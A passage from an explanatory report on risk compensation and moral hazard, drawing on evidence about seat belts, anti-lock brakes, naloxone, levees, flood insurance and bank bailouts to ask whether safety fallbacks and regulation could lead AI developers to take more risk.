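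A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything he or she had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The same rule applied to tied players, but losers faced no risk of a setback.

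The table shows how often each group chose Unsafe from the second round onward. The last column is this report's own calculation. It assumes that winners chose Unsafe as often as everyone else, although they actually chose it somewhat more often.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Winner's chance of a setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33% |
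| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 51% |

Participants in the 60% group took no more risks than those in the 90% group. They could have taken many more, since the offset would have been about 155% if they had always chosen Unsafe. Game theory also gave a reason to expect more risk-taking at 60%. In a simplified version of the game, the best strategy at 90% is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent, while at 60% it is to start with Unsafe.

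Participants chose Unsafe about 8 percentage points more often in the 10% group than in the 60% group. This extra risk-taking offset only about 3% of the benefit of the lower maximum. But the comparison couldn't have shown a large offset, because even always choosing Unsafe would have cancelled only 16% of the benefit.

The increase may not be real either. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk, the difference in results between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

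The experiment therefore gives little evidence that people in a race respond to a lower private risk. They seem to have paid more attention to their opponents. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. A developer that behaves like this might ignore a new fallback until a rival uses it to release something riskier, and then do the same.

Participants who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, like the capable but losing state in the two-state model. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their planned comparisons had found nothing. When both players had just chosen Safe, participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. When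 a participant had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction.

The experiment varied only the probability of a setback, not its severity, and a setback always took everything. To test a fallback, the researchers could keep the maximum risk at 60% but let the winner keep half the money after a setback. For a participant who cares only about average earnings, this is the same as halving the risk. Someone who especially dreads losing everything might respond more strongly. The experiment also left out harm to third parties, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

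### When rules for one firm relax another

A developer's choices also depend on the companies that build products with its systems. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts the system for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer invests in safety first, and then the specialist adds more. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.

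In the simplest example, revenue equals the product's level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two firms split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety up to 0.49. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 by itself to sell anything. The specialist earns 0.245 and spends 0.240, so it makes a small profit and stays in the market. The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

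By this report's calculation, a weaker rule could do more damage. A minimum of 0.38 would lower safety to 0.38, but one below 0.375 would have no effect, because the developer would earn more by continuing to invest. A minimum above 0.5, the level the firms would have reached without a rule, can't reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this kind, some rule aimed only at the specialist will backfire whenever the two firms share the revenue.

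Regulating both firms avoids the problem. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, the product is twice as safe as it was without rules, and each firm's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. The firms wouldn't reach this outcome on their own. Each pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only half the revenue from it, so each would cut its own spending if the rules allowed it.

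This model of crowding out treats safety as a single number that could represent either a lower probability of failure or a lower severity. It adds the two firms' contributions together, which suits prevention better than fallbacks. If the developer makes failures less likely and the specialist makes them less severe, expected harm is the probability of failure multiplied by its severity. Suppose a regulator requires a hospital supplier to provide a manual backup that halves the harm from each failure. Each failure the developer prevents then avoids half as much harm as before, so the developer's testing is worth less. The developer might cut back for that reason alone, even if no one else took over any of its testing.

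## Did seat belts and overdose antidotes make people take more risk?

In the models, an offset can be small, full or more than full. To find out how large it usually is, researchers have to study how people behaved when their mistakes became less harmful. The best-studied example is drivers, for whom a crash is the failure and a seat belt is a fallback.

### Peltzman's full offset

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a windscreen that resists penetration, a padded instrument panel and a dual braking system. All except the braking system are meant to reduce injuries once a crash happens.

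Sam Peltzman's 1975 study used national figures to test whether these rules saved lives. Using data from 1947 to 1965, he fitted equations relating road deaths to factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the share of young people in the population. He then projected how many people would have died in the following years without the new rules, and found that the actual number was about the same. Fewer car occupants died than the equations predicted, but more pedestrians and other people outside cars did. His most confident conclusion, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes, was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". His longer *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) was more cautious about driver behaviour, calling the evidence broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

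The projection is the weak point, because any other change after 1965 that wasn't in the equations looks like an effect of the rules, and we can't observe what would have happened in the United States without them. Deaths outside cars can also rise because more people walk, cycle or ride motorcycles.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants. Peltzman agreed that the rules protected occupants, so those findings alone don't refute him. The dispute is about whether the rules also led drivers to kill more people outside the car. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, re-examined Peltzman's claim that the standards had saved no lives and found that it depended heavily on how he had set up his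 equations.

### Seat-belt laws in the United States

Seat-belt laws later gave researchers a better test, because US states passed them at different times. New York's was the first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared road deaths across the states from 1983 to 1997. States that had not yet passed a law served as a comparison, so nationwide changes such as safer cars would not distort the result.

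Cohen and Einav counted deaths inside and outside cars separately. A seat belt protects the people in the car, but not a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist whom the car hits. If wearing belts makes drivers careless, deaths among people outside the car should rise.

Places with higher seat belt use had more deaths, both inside and outside cars. Belts may have made drivers take more risk, but people are also more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, which could explain the pattern. To separate the two explanations, Cohen and Einav looked only at the changes in belt use that seat belt laws produced. Primary laws, which let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Secondary laws, which police can enforce only after stopping a driver for something else, raised it by about 11 points.

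Each additional percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Deaths outside cars did not change by a statistically significant amount, and neither did the number of accidents in the 17 states with usable records.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out an offset, so the table shows how large the offset could be. Cohen and Einav modelled deaths in two ways, and the table converts both sets of results into offsets. This report's own calculations for the conversion treat the number of occupants saved as exact and count only extra deaths outside cars.

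| How deaths respond to belt use | Best estimate of the offset | Top of the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| By a fixed number for each percentage point | 13% | 40% |
| By a fixed percentage for each 1% rise in use | −5% | 21% |

A full offset of the kind Peltzman reported is therefore very unlikely, but a small one is quite possible.

Drivers might also take extra risks that mostly endanger themselves, such as speeding on empty roads, which a count of deaths outside cars would miss. The government expected a rise in belt use from 68% to 90% to save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav's estimates imply only 1,500 to 3,000. More dangerous driving could explain part of the gap, but Cohen and Einav attribute it to the government's reliance on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, which differs from roadside counts. Careful drivers also tend to buckle up first, so some of the new belt users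 may have been unlikely to crash anyway.

In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, deaths outside cars rose by about 9% in states that started with a primary law. This points towards an offset, but they could not explain the increase. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the work with data up to 2019, and the increase was no longer statistically significant. Primary laws reduced deaths among occupants by 5% to 9%, and most of the comparisons found no change in deaths outside cars. However, in three of the four analyses weighted by state population, deaths outside cars rose after states upgraded from a secondary law to a primary one.

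The benefit also seems to last. Anderson and colleagues estimate that a primary seat belt law reduced occupants' deaths by about 5% in its first year and by almost 9% after four or more years. This is evidence against the theory of risk homeostasis, which predicts that the benefit will fade.

### Safety measures that drivers did respond to

Drivers have responded more clearly to some other measures. In Munich, the psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed a taxi company that had fitted some of its cars with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard. Over three years, the cars with the new brakes had about as many accidents as the others. Instruments recorded more very hard braking in the cars with anti-lock brakes. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a car had, also noticed sharper cornering and less accurate lane-keeping in those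 cars. Riskier driving therefore offset roughly all of the brakes' safety benefit. The company later made drivers pay part of the repair costs, and its overall accident rate dropped.

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and slows the car when it gets too close to the vehicle in front. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, tracked 40 drivers around Boston and found that the drivers were 24% more likely to speed on motorways when the system was on. This may not be risk compensation, because a driver who sets the system slightly above the limit will stay above it for miles without deciding again to speed.

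NASCAR racing provides better evidence about fallbacks because many of its safety improvements protect drivers in a crash. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer, but this offset only part of the safety benefit. Racing data are also unusually good because officials log every crash and all the drivers have the same goal.

Insurance also seems to affect driving. *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018) contrasts the small effect Cohen and Einav found for seat belts with a later study by Cohen and Dehejia, which found that car insurance caused a large increase in traffic deaths. The insurance effect is moral hazard rather than risk compensation.

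The road evidence doesn't show that fallbacks consistently invite more risk than prevention does, though one might expect them to because they remove the worst consequences of a mistake. Munich's taxi drivers seem to have offset the whole safety benefit of anti-lock brakes, a form of prevention, by taking more risk. Ordinary drivers hardly responded to seat belts, which are a fallback, but racing drivers did take more risk when they had fallbacks.

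Whether drivers take more risk seems to depend more on what they notice and stand to gain than on the kind of safety measure. Drivers notice better brakes at every junction and can use them to arrive sooner. A seat belt feels the same on a safe trip as on a dangerous one, and most drivers don't expect to crash on any given day. Racing drivers, by contrast, expect to crash fairly often, and taking slightly more risk can win them a race.

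### Naloxone

Naloxone is a drug that reverses an opioid overdose if someone gives it in time, so it helps only after an overdose has started. US states gradually made it easier to get, for example by letting pharmacists supply it without an individual prescription. Some politicians worried that people would take more opioids if they knew an antidote was nearby.

Doleac and Mukherjee's 2018 paper supported the worry that the overdose antidote naloxone leads people to take more risk with opioids. They compared cities in states that had passed naloxone laws with cities in states that had not yet passed them. After the laws, opioid-related emergency visits rose by 15% and opioid-related thefts by 30%, while deaths did not fall. In the Midwest, opioid deaths rose by 14%. The published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), kept the main findings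 on visits, theft and deaths but concluded that naloxone still has "a clear and important role in harm reduction".

If these laws made each overdose less deadly but total deaths stayed the same, an increase in overdoses fully offset the benefit. By the break-even rule, 15% more overdoses would cancel a 13% reduction in the chance that an overdose kills.

But emergency visits are a poor measure of overdoses. Greene, in *Restrictive Covenants in Emergency Medicine Employment Contracts*, a news column for emergency doctors, reports the objection that people who receive naloxone are supposed to go to hospital afterwards. Visits can therefore rise because people who would have died at home survive and go to hospital, without anyone taking more drugs. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, was also expanding at the time, which gave more people access to emergency care.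 Doleac and Mukherjee reanalysed parts of their data and stood by their conclusions.

They also acknowledge that they cannot separate two effects. Naloxone might encourage people to take more risk, but it also saves people who then go on using opioids and may overdose again. Only the first effect is risk compensation. The second is a result of saving lives, so it would be strange to count it against the drug.

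*With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees, Sabia and colleagues, 2019) used yearly state death records from 1999 to 2014 and found that naloxone laws reduced opioid deaths by 9% to 10%. Their 2017 draft also found no increase in the recreational use of prescription painkillers. The fall in deaths came mainly from states that adopted naloxone laws before 2011, so the finding depends on only a few laws. Doleac and Mukherjee argue that their estimates are more precise because they use monthly data for smaller areas, include 2015 and control for more of the other opioid laws.

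*Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone* (Peet, Powell and Pacula, 2024) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. Until 2016, pharmacies mostly sold naloxone as an injection that took some training to give. Then Narcan, a nasal spray that anyone could use, became available. Laws that let pharmacists supply naloxone directly added 1.4 pharmacy claims per 100,000 residents before Narcan and 9.2 afterwards in the same states. Deaths from non-synthetic opioids, such as heroin, did not fall measurably before Narcan but fell significantly afterwards.

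On this account, the early laws failed to reduce deaths because they put little naloxone into people's hands, so risk compensation isn't needed to explain the result. But pharmacy records miss the kits that community groups hand out. By Doleac and Mukherjee's figures, one city programme in Baltimore went from about 42 kits a month to 769 after Maryland changed its law. Peet and colleagues' main measure of deaths also leaves out fentanyl and other synthetic opioids, so it would miss people who responded to naloxone by switching to something stronger, a response Doleac and Mukherjee suspected.

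*A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* (Alexeev, 2026) is the most direct challenge to their results. It reports that the original study used wrong dates for the laws, invalid statistical tests and internet search data whose origin no one can verify. After correcting these problems, Alexeev found no increase in emergency admissions for opioids. Alexeev told Filter, a magazine that favours harm reduction, that the corrected estimate was "a very precise zero". Filter's article, *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone "Moral Hazard" Paper*, adds that the hospital data had missing quarters for 15 states.

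Other researchers have asked drug users directly. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) followed 189 people in and around Melbourne who injected drugs and had received naloxone and training in how to use it. On average, they injected 10.0 times a week before the training and 12.9 times after it. After accounting for other changes in the participants' lives, such as housing and drug treatment, the researchers estimated a 9% decrease, with a range of uncertainty from a 31% decrease to a 20% increase. The study therefore rules out a large increase but not a modest one.

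A 2022 review by Tse and colleagues, *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?*, found no evidence that take-home naloxone increased opioid use or overdoses. Five of the reviewed studies measured heroin use, and none found an increase. However, few of the reviewed studies controlled for other influences.

The newest evidence suggests that riskier drug use is unlikely to cancel out all of naloxone's benefit, and it may not cancel out any. Users have some reason not to rely on naloxone, because it can bring on extremely unpleasant withdrawal and a person who has overdosed needs someone else to give it.

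New HIV treatments, which made the infection much less deadly, did change behaviour. Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman (2006), cited by Doleac and Mukherjee, found that treatment more than doubled the number of sexual partners that HIV-positive people had. Better health could account for some of that increase, but Chan, Hamilton and Papageorge (2015) found that HIV-negative men also took more sexual risks once catching the virus had become less dangerous.

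### When individuals respond

Hedlund's lecture on injury prevention, published in 2000, gives four conditions that make risk compensation more likely:

- People notice the safety measure.
- It affects them personally.
- They have a reason to take more risk.
- They are free to do so.

Munich's taxi drivers met all four conditions. They could feel the brakes working, a faster trip left time for another fare, and nobody was supervising them on the road. Making them pay for repairs weakened the third condition. Someone driving to work in a seat belt has much less reason to take risks, since speeding might save two minutes. Traffic and police also limit how fast he can go. Naloxone often meets the second condition only weakly, because the kit in a user's bag mostly protects his friends. It protects him only if one of them is there and knows how to use it.

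These conditions are a useful guide, but they fit some of the results better in hindsight than they would have in advance. Someone using them in 1984 could reasonably have predicted that drivers would notice their belts, feel safer and speed up.

For most people in everyday situations, extra risk-taking seems to cancel well under half of a measure's safety benefit, and the effect is often too small to detect. It can be much larger when taking more risk brings an immediate reward, as with taxi drivers and racing drivers. An AI company that builds its own rollback tool may be more like these drivers than like commuters, because it knows what the tool does, benefits from it directly, can earn money from an earlier release and largely sets its own schedule.

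### Why a slow response is hard to measure

Most of these studies test for a change within a few years. Colledge-Frisby and colleagues expected any response to come while people still had the naloxone, so they used only the first interview after each person's training and would have missed a habit that took three years to form.

Waiting longer brings a different problem, because other things change in the meantime. By mid-2017 every US state had passed laws broadening access to naloxone, so there were no states without such laws left for comparison. Overdose deaths have fallen recently, but *Availability of Naloxone in Retail Pharmacies Following Introduction of Over-the-Counter Status* (2026) notes that changes in the fentanyl supply may explain part of the decline.

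Comparing states also hides any response that all states share. If belts gradually made Americans everywhere more comfortable driving fast, Cohen and Einav's method would treat this as a national trend unrelated to belts. Legislators might also have raised speed limits partly because belts had made crashes easier to survive. Cohen and Einav estimate that limits of 70 miles per hour or more raised deaths by about 9% among occupants and 19% among people outside cars. They follow the usual practice of counting these limits as a separate cause, but if belts contributed to the higher limits, some of those deaths should be included in the offset.

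A study could easily miss a slow increase in risk-taking. Suppose a fallback reduces deaths by 10% at first, but people then take more risk each year, shrinking that reduction by half a percentage point a year. After four years, deaths would still be 8% below where they started, which is hard to distinguish from 10% in noisy data, but after 20 years the benefit would be gone.

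## Do levees and disaster aid draw people into danger?

People respond to flood protection by building houses that stand for decades, whereas a driver can change speed in a second. Flood studies are therefore a good place to look for slow responses, which traffic studies tend to miss.

The geographer Gilbert White raised the problem in *Human Adjustment to Floods*, a 1942 dissertation that the University of Chicago published in 1945. A pamphlet from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many of America's levees, credits White with showing that flood-control works can increase the damage when people develop the land behind them. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' profile *Gilbert F. White, PhD* quotes his best-known line: "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man." White later led a study of American towns, after the country had spent $4 billion on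 flood protection in 21 years. The study found that people were rushing to build on land that floods, according to *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, an article in the magazine Resources.

Researchers now call this the levee effect. A levee is a raised bank that keeps a river off the land beside it. It stops the small floods that used to come every few years, so people build on the land. After a while, few residents remember a flood, and people stop preparing for one. When the river does rise above the levee, it floods far more homes than it would have before the levee was built.

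In 1964, the village of Char Jabbar in Bangladesh got new levees, and many people moved in. A cyclone sent water over the levees in 1970 and killed about 6,000 people, according to *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*. We can't tell from the death toll how many of the victims had moved there because of the levees.

### When the small floods stop

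Suppose a riverside town suffers $1 million of flood damage every year, and about once a century a huge flood does another $100 million. The huge flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, so it adds $1 million to the expected yearly damage, for a total of $2 million. The town then builds a levee that stops the yearly floods but not the huge one. The figures are invented, and the calculations are this report's own.

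| Situation | Yearly floods | Hundred-year flood | Expected harm per year | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | $1 million | $100 million | $2 million | – |
| Levee, no new building | 0 | $100 million | $1 million | 0% |
| Levee, some new building | 0 | $150 million | $1.5 million | 50% |
| Levee, twice as much to lose | 0 | $200 million | $2 million | 100% |
| Levee, three times as much to lose | 0 | $300 million | $3 million | 200% |

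Expected harm is higher than before the levee if the hundred-year flood would now do more than $200 million of damage. That threshold depends on how much of the original harm came from small floods. If the yearly floods had cost $9 million instead of $1 million, damage from the hundred-year flood would have to grow more than tenfold.

After some new building, the levee still lowers expected harm by a quarter, but the worst flood is now 50% more damaging. The town might not discover the increase for a long time, because it has a 74% chance of going 30 years without a huge flood. During that time, the levee will seem to have ended flood damage.

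It may still be reasonable for a town to grow and have more to lose if its residents like living by the river, understand the danger and pay for flood damage themselves.

### What happened behind American levees

In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) used about 70 years of land-use records to study thousands of American levee systems. They compared urban growth on protected floodplains with growth in the surrounding counties, before and after each levee was built. After construction, growth sped up more behind the levees than in the surrounding counties, especially in the central and western United States.

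Engineers may have put levees where towns were about to expand anyway, which would produce the same pattern. In some counties, growth slowed after the levee was built. Ding and colleagues also find that the levee effect may have reversed over time, which they attribute to better floodplain laws.

*Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) makes a tighter comparison, between neighbourhoods just inside and just outside areas protected by levees, from 1940 to 2010. The 1936 Flood Control Act began the largest expansion of levees in American history, covering about 5% of the country's land. In 1940, homes in the areas that later had levees were worth 15% to 21% less than homes across the boundary. Their values caught up over the following decades.

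The effect on population is less clear. Comparisons close to the boundary mostly show that protected neighbourhoods became denser. A broader comparison within counties shows that protected neighbourhoods gained people for about four decades, then fell behind by 2000. The rise in house prices isn't conclusive, because part of a home's price is the land, which remains after a flood.

Rules that keep people off a floodplain may create a similar problem at its edge. Many American rules apply to the 100-year floodplain, where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* finds that 24% of the country's developed land lies within 250 metres of that zone, where floods can still happen. Towns have long grown up near rivers, though, so the clustering alone doesn't prove the rules caused it.

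### Lower danger, other people's money and lost experience

A family might move in behind a levee for three reasons. The land floods less often, so living there is less dangerous, and moving in for that reason is risk compensation. Taxpayers may have paid for the levee and may help pay for repairs after a flood, which creates moral hazard. The family may also underrate the danger because nobody on the street has seen a flood. Charging residents the full cost of the levee and repairs would remove only the moral hazard.

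Flood insurance gives a fairly direct test of moral hazard because it pays for damage without preventing floods. The US federal government sells this insurance at subsidised prices. Residents could get full cover only after their community received a detailed flood map, and officials drew up the maps in a fairly haphazard order. Peralta and Scott (2023), in *Does the National Flood Insurance Program Drive Migration to Higher Risk Areas?*, used that order to compare counties that got their maps at different times, with population data from tax returns for 1990 to 2011.

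The maps raised population by 4% to 5%. The increase was about 5 percentage points larger for each standard deviation of past flood frequency, so the insurance had more effect in places that flooded more often. Most of the increase came from residents who would otherwise have left, and the evidence that newcomers moved in was weaker.

Even a 5% increase matters, because the extra homes add to flood damage and the programme provides no physical protection to offset it. The programme does help families afford repairs, and Peralta and Scott don't claim to show that it does more harm than good.

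By contrast, a study of Florida by Browne and colleagues, which Peralta and Scott discuss, found that housing development shifted from coastal to non-coastal counties after communities joined the programme. Browne and colleagues suggest that the programme's flood-safety requirements made building on the coast more expensive, which outweighed the attraction of cheap insurance. Conditions attached to aid can therefore cancel the incentive to take more risk.

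Removing aid has a much larger effect than the one Peralta and Scott found. In the 1980s, the US government stopped providing flood insurance, disaster aid and infrastructure money on certain stretches of coast, though people could still build there. *Removing Development Incentives in Risky Areas Promotes Climate Adaptation* (Druckenmiller, Liao and colleagues, 2024) matched these areas with similar ones that kept their federal support. Four decades later, development was 83% less dense in the areas without support and 37% denser in areas next to them, according to Claims Journal's *Removing U.S. Subsidies Curbed Building in Climate Risk Zones, Study Finds* (2024). Some of the building probably moved to those neighboring areas, but flood damage fell overall.

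The 83% figure reflects more than moral hazard. The law withdrew several kinds of support at once, and a place without public money for roads or sewers is hard to build on even if it never floods. In some states, development increased in the areas that lost federal support. RFF's *Fewer Federal Incentives May Help At-Risk Communities Adapt to Climate Change* (2024), a summary from the institute behind the study, suggests that state and local governments may have offered their own subsidies.

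Firefighting lowers the danger to homeowners and makes the public pay for their protection. In *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States*, Baylis and Boomhower (2023) used firefighting records from the American West to estimate how much more agencies spend on a wildfire when there are homes nearby. Over time, the expected cost of this protection can exceed 20% of a home's value, or more than $80,000 for a $400,000 house.

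This subsidy is largest where the fire hazard is greatest. NBER's *Building in Wildland-Urban Interface Areas Boosts Wildfire Costs* (2020), a summary of an earlier version of the study, adds that home buyers and local authorities don't take firefighting costs into account when they decide where to build. The 20% figure measures the incentive to build in dangerous places, not how many houses people built because of it.

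When people stop experiencing small disasters, a large one can be worse, even if nobody moves into danger. Residents who have been through a few minor floods know when to leave and have learned to keep valuables upstairs. *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences* (Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues, 2018) describes research linking flood protection to complacency and poorer preparation.

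In their lecture slides *Sea Level Rise*, Balboni and Hsiao (2023) cite evidence that cities with more floods suffer less from them and that countries with more cyclones lose less from an additional one. Learning could explain both findings, but so could stronger defences or the departure of the people most at risk.

### Why governments find it hard to refuse help

In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used a floodplain to illustrate a general problem. The best outcome might be for nobody to live there. But if people build houses anyway, protecting them may become the government's best choice, and people who expect that protection have a reason to build.

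Suppose 100 families would each gain $20,000 from living beside a river rather than uphill, but would each expect to lose $50,000 to floods. Without help, they stay uphill. A levee that stops the floods would cost $4 million. Once all 100 houses are on the floodplain, the levee would prevent $5 million of losses, so the government would build it. If the families foresee this, they move in and gain $2 million in total, while taxpayers spend $4 million. The country ends up $2 million worse off than if everyone had stayed uphill.

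The government would like to announce beforehand that it will never build the levee, but people have little reason to believe it, because the levee will be worth building once the houses are there. Economists call this a commitment problem. In the example, the government could credibly refuse to protect fewer than 80 houses, since the levee would cost more than the losses it prevented. A developer who builds a large estate therefore has a better chance of getting a levee than a single family.

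Disaster aid creates the same problem. After a flood, few governments would leave people without food or shelter because they had ignored a warning.

Jakarta faces the commitment problem on a large scale. Balboni and Hsiao put its population at 32 million and expect 35% of the city to be below sea level by 2050. *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta* (Hsiao 2023) models how developers and residents respond to the government's plan for a sea wall. In the model, fewer people move inland, even over the long run, because they expect the government to protect the coast. Incentives to live inland reduce this effect.

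These results come from a simulation, but property prices offer some support. Balboni and Hsiao report that flood risk alone can't explain property prices in Jakarta, but the expectation of government protection can. They also describe how coastal residents can force the city to defend them, and how the city can force the national government to help. Today's government can also force future governments to keep defending whatever it allows people to build, since future governments can't go back and stop the construction.

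Indonesia now plans to build a 500-kilometre sea wall along Java's northern coast. In The Jakarta Post's *Govt struggles to make 80b sea wall project financially viable* (2025), a bank analyst says any profits would probably come from rising land values in reclaimed or newly developed areas. If so, the $80 billion wall would make a profit only by attracting development, which would make its failure more costly. The government was still preparing to build it in July 2026, according to RRI's *Indonesia Links Sea-Level Rise Risk Assessment to Giant Sea Wall Plans* (2026).

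Ouazad and Kahn estimate the effect of commitment by simulating two kinds of government. The first can commit to a plan, so it builds some levees and lets them gradually decay, which discourages people from moving in. The second decides again each decade what is best for the people already there. It builds a much larger levee system, and three to four times as many people move into the floodplain. Even a levee that lasts only one decade can affect a neighbourhood for more than five decades, because moving is expensive and people like to live near others.

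Governments can sometimes keep a promise to refuse help. The American law that removed aid from risky coasts has survived for four decades, and Informed Infrastructure's *Coastal Barrier Protection Informs Adaptation Strategies* reports that the law's renewal in November 2024 added 294,000 acres. The promise was probably easier to keep because the government made it before many people had moved in.

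### A lower average and a worse worst case

Levees can make the worst floods more destructive even when they attract no new building. UC Davis describes a study of the Sny Island levee system, which prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mainly on farms. But up to a third of the homes behind it face a higher risk of flood damage than they would without the levee, because a levee failure is so destructive. The levee also pushes water elsewhere, raising floods in Hannibal, Missouri, by up to eight feet.

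Levees can still be worthwhile overall despite these drawbacks. The Sny levee's overall savings are large, and a strong enough barrier can be worth building even if many people move in behind it. In the earlier example, suppose a flood could overtop the town's levee only once in 10,000 years instead of once in a hundred. By this report's calculation, that flood would have to cause more than $20 billion in losses before expected harm was higher than it had been without a levee. The Netherlands strengthened its sea defences after a flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people, and it has not had a comparable disaster since, although millions of its people live below sea level.

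A hundred losses of $1 million and one loss of $100 million count equally in expected harm. But a town that can repair a few houses every year may never recover from losing every house at once. Someone who cares most about avoiding ruin could therefore reasonably reject a levee that lowers the average loss if it also made a ruinous loss more likely.

Safeguards that remove an AI system's frequent small failures could have a similar effect. Suppose a filter catches nearly all the everyday mistakes of a company's AI agent. The company gives the agent more important work, and the employees who used to check its work move to other jobs or get out of practice. An error that gets past the filter now does more damage, even though losses in a normal year have fallen. A company can switch off an agent much faster than a city can move inland, but it may hesitate if none of its employees still know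 how to do the agent's work.

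## Do bailouts, insurance and liability caps make firms less careful?

Drivers and homeowners who misjudge a risk can lose their lives or their homes, but a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested. If the company does more damage than it can pay for, others bear the rest. AI developers are companies, so the behaviour of banks and of firms that run factories and power plants is a closer guide to theirs than that of drivers and homeowners.

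### Why a rescue makes a gamble attractive

Suppose a bank's owners put in $10 million and borrow $90 million. A safe plan would turn the $100 million into $105 million. A gamble would be equally likely to leave the bank with $130 million or $60 million. The gamble leaves $95 million on average, so it is the worse plan.

If the gamble fails, the owners lose their $10 million but owe nothing more, and the lenders get back only $60 million. Lenders who expect this will demand $120 million if the gamble succeeds, because otherwise they would lose money on average. The owners would then keep $10 million half the time and nothing the other half, so they prefer the safe plan.

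Now suppose everyone knows that the government will repay the lenders if the bank fails. The lenders stop worrying about the gamble, so they ask for $90 million whichever plan the bank follows. The table shows what the owners can expect. The figures are invented, and the calculations are this report's own.

| Plan | Average value of the bank | Owners' average share, no rescue | Owners' average share, certain rescue |
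|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $105 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Gamble | $95 million | $5 million | $20 million |

If a rescue is certain, the owners choose the gamble, and taxpayers pay $30 million half the time. Even without that certainty, the gamble in this example is worthwhile for the owners whenever lenders think a rescue is more likely than not.

The owners lose everything when the gamble fails, even with the rescue. The moral hazard here comes from the rescue making lenders careless, so it remains even when a bailout wipes out the shareholders, as politicians often promise it will.

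Guarantees could also make banks safer. A guaranteed bank can borrow cheaply for years to come, so its owners have more to lose if it fails. If the owners in the example expected a failure to lose them future business worth more than $10 million to them, they would choose the safe plan despite the rescue. Theory alone can't settle which effect is stronger.

### What banks did

Rescued banks are usually in trouble already, so comparing them with other banks would make rescues look dangerous. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, avoided this problem by using regional politics in Germany, which affected how likely a troubled bank was to get help but supposedly had no direct effect on how much risk it took. They used records for 1995 to 2006 to estimate each bank's chance of a rescue, then checked whether banks with better chances got into trouble more often.

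An increase of two standard deviations in the expectation of rescue, from fairly low to fairly high, raised a bank's chance of official distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. By this report's calculation, a rescue policy with that effect would still reduce expected harm if it cut the harm from each distressed bank by more than about 30%.

Part of the increase could come from how officials recorded distress. A bank counted as distressed if it received new capital or had to merge with another bank, so officials who were quick to hand out capital might have recorded more distress among equally risky banks. An earlier draft, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2011), assumes that every rescued bank would otherwise have closed, but acknowledges that nobody can know this. The draft does report similar results with other measures of risk.

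A court case allowed a cleaner test by removing protection from banks that weren't in crisis. German savings banks had a state guarantee until 2001, when the European Union ordered its removal after private banks complained of unfair competition. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) followed 452 savings banks and about 88,000 of their business customers from 1996 to 2006.

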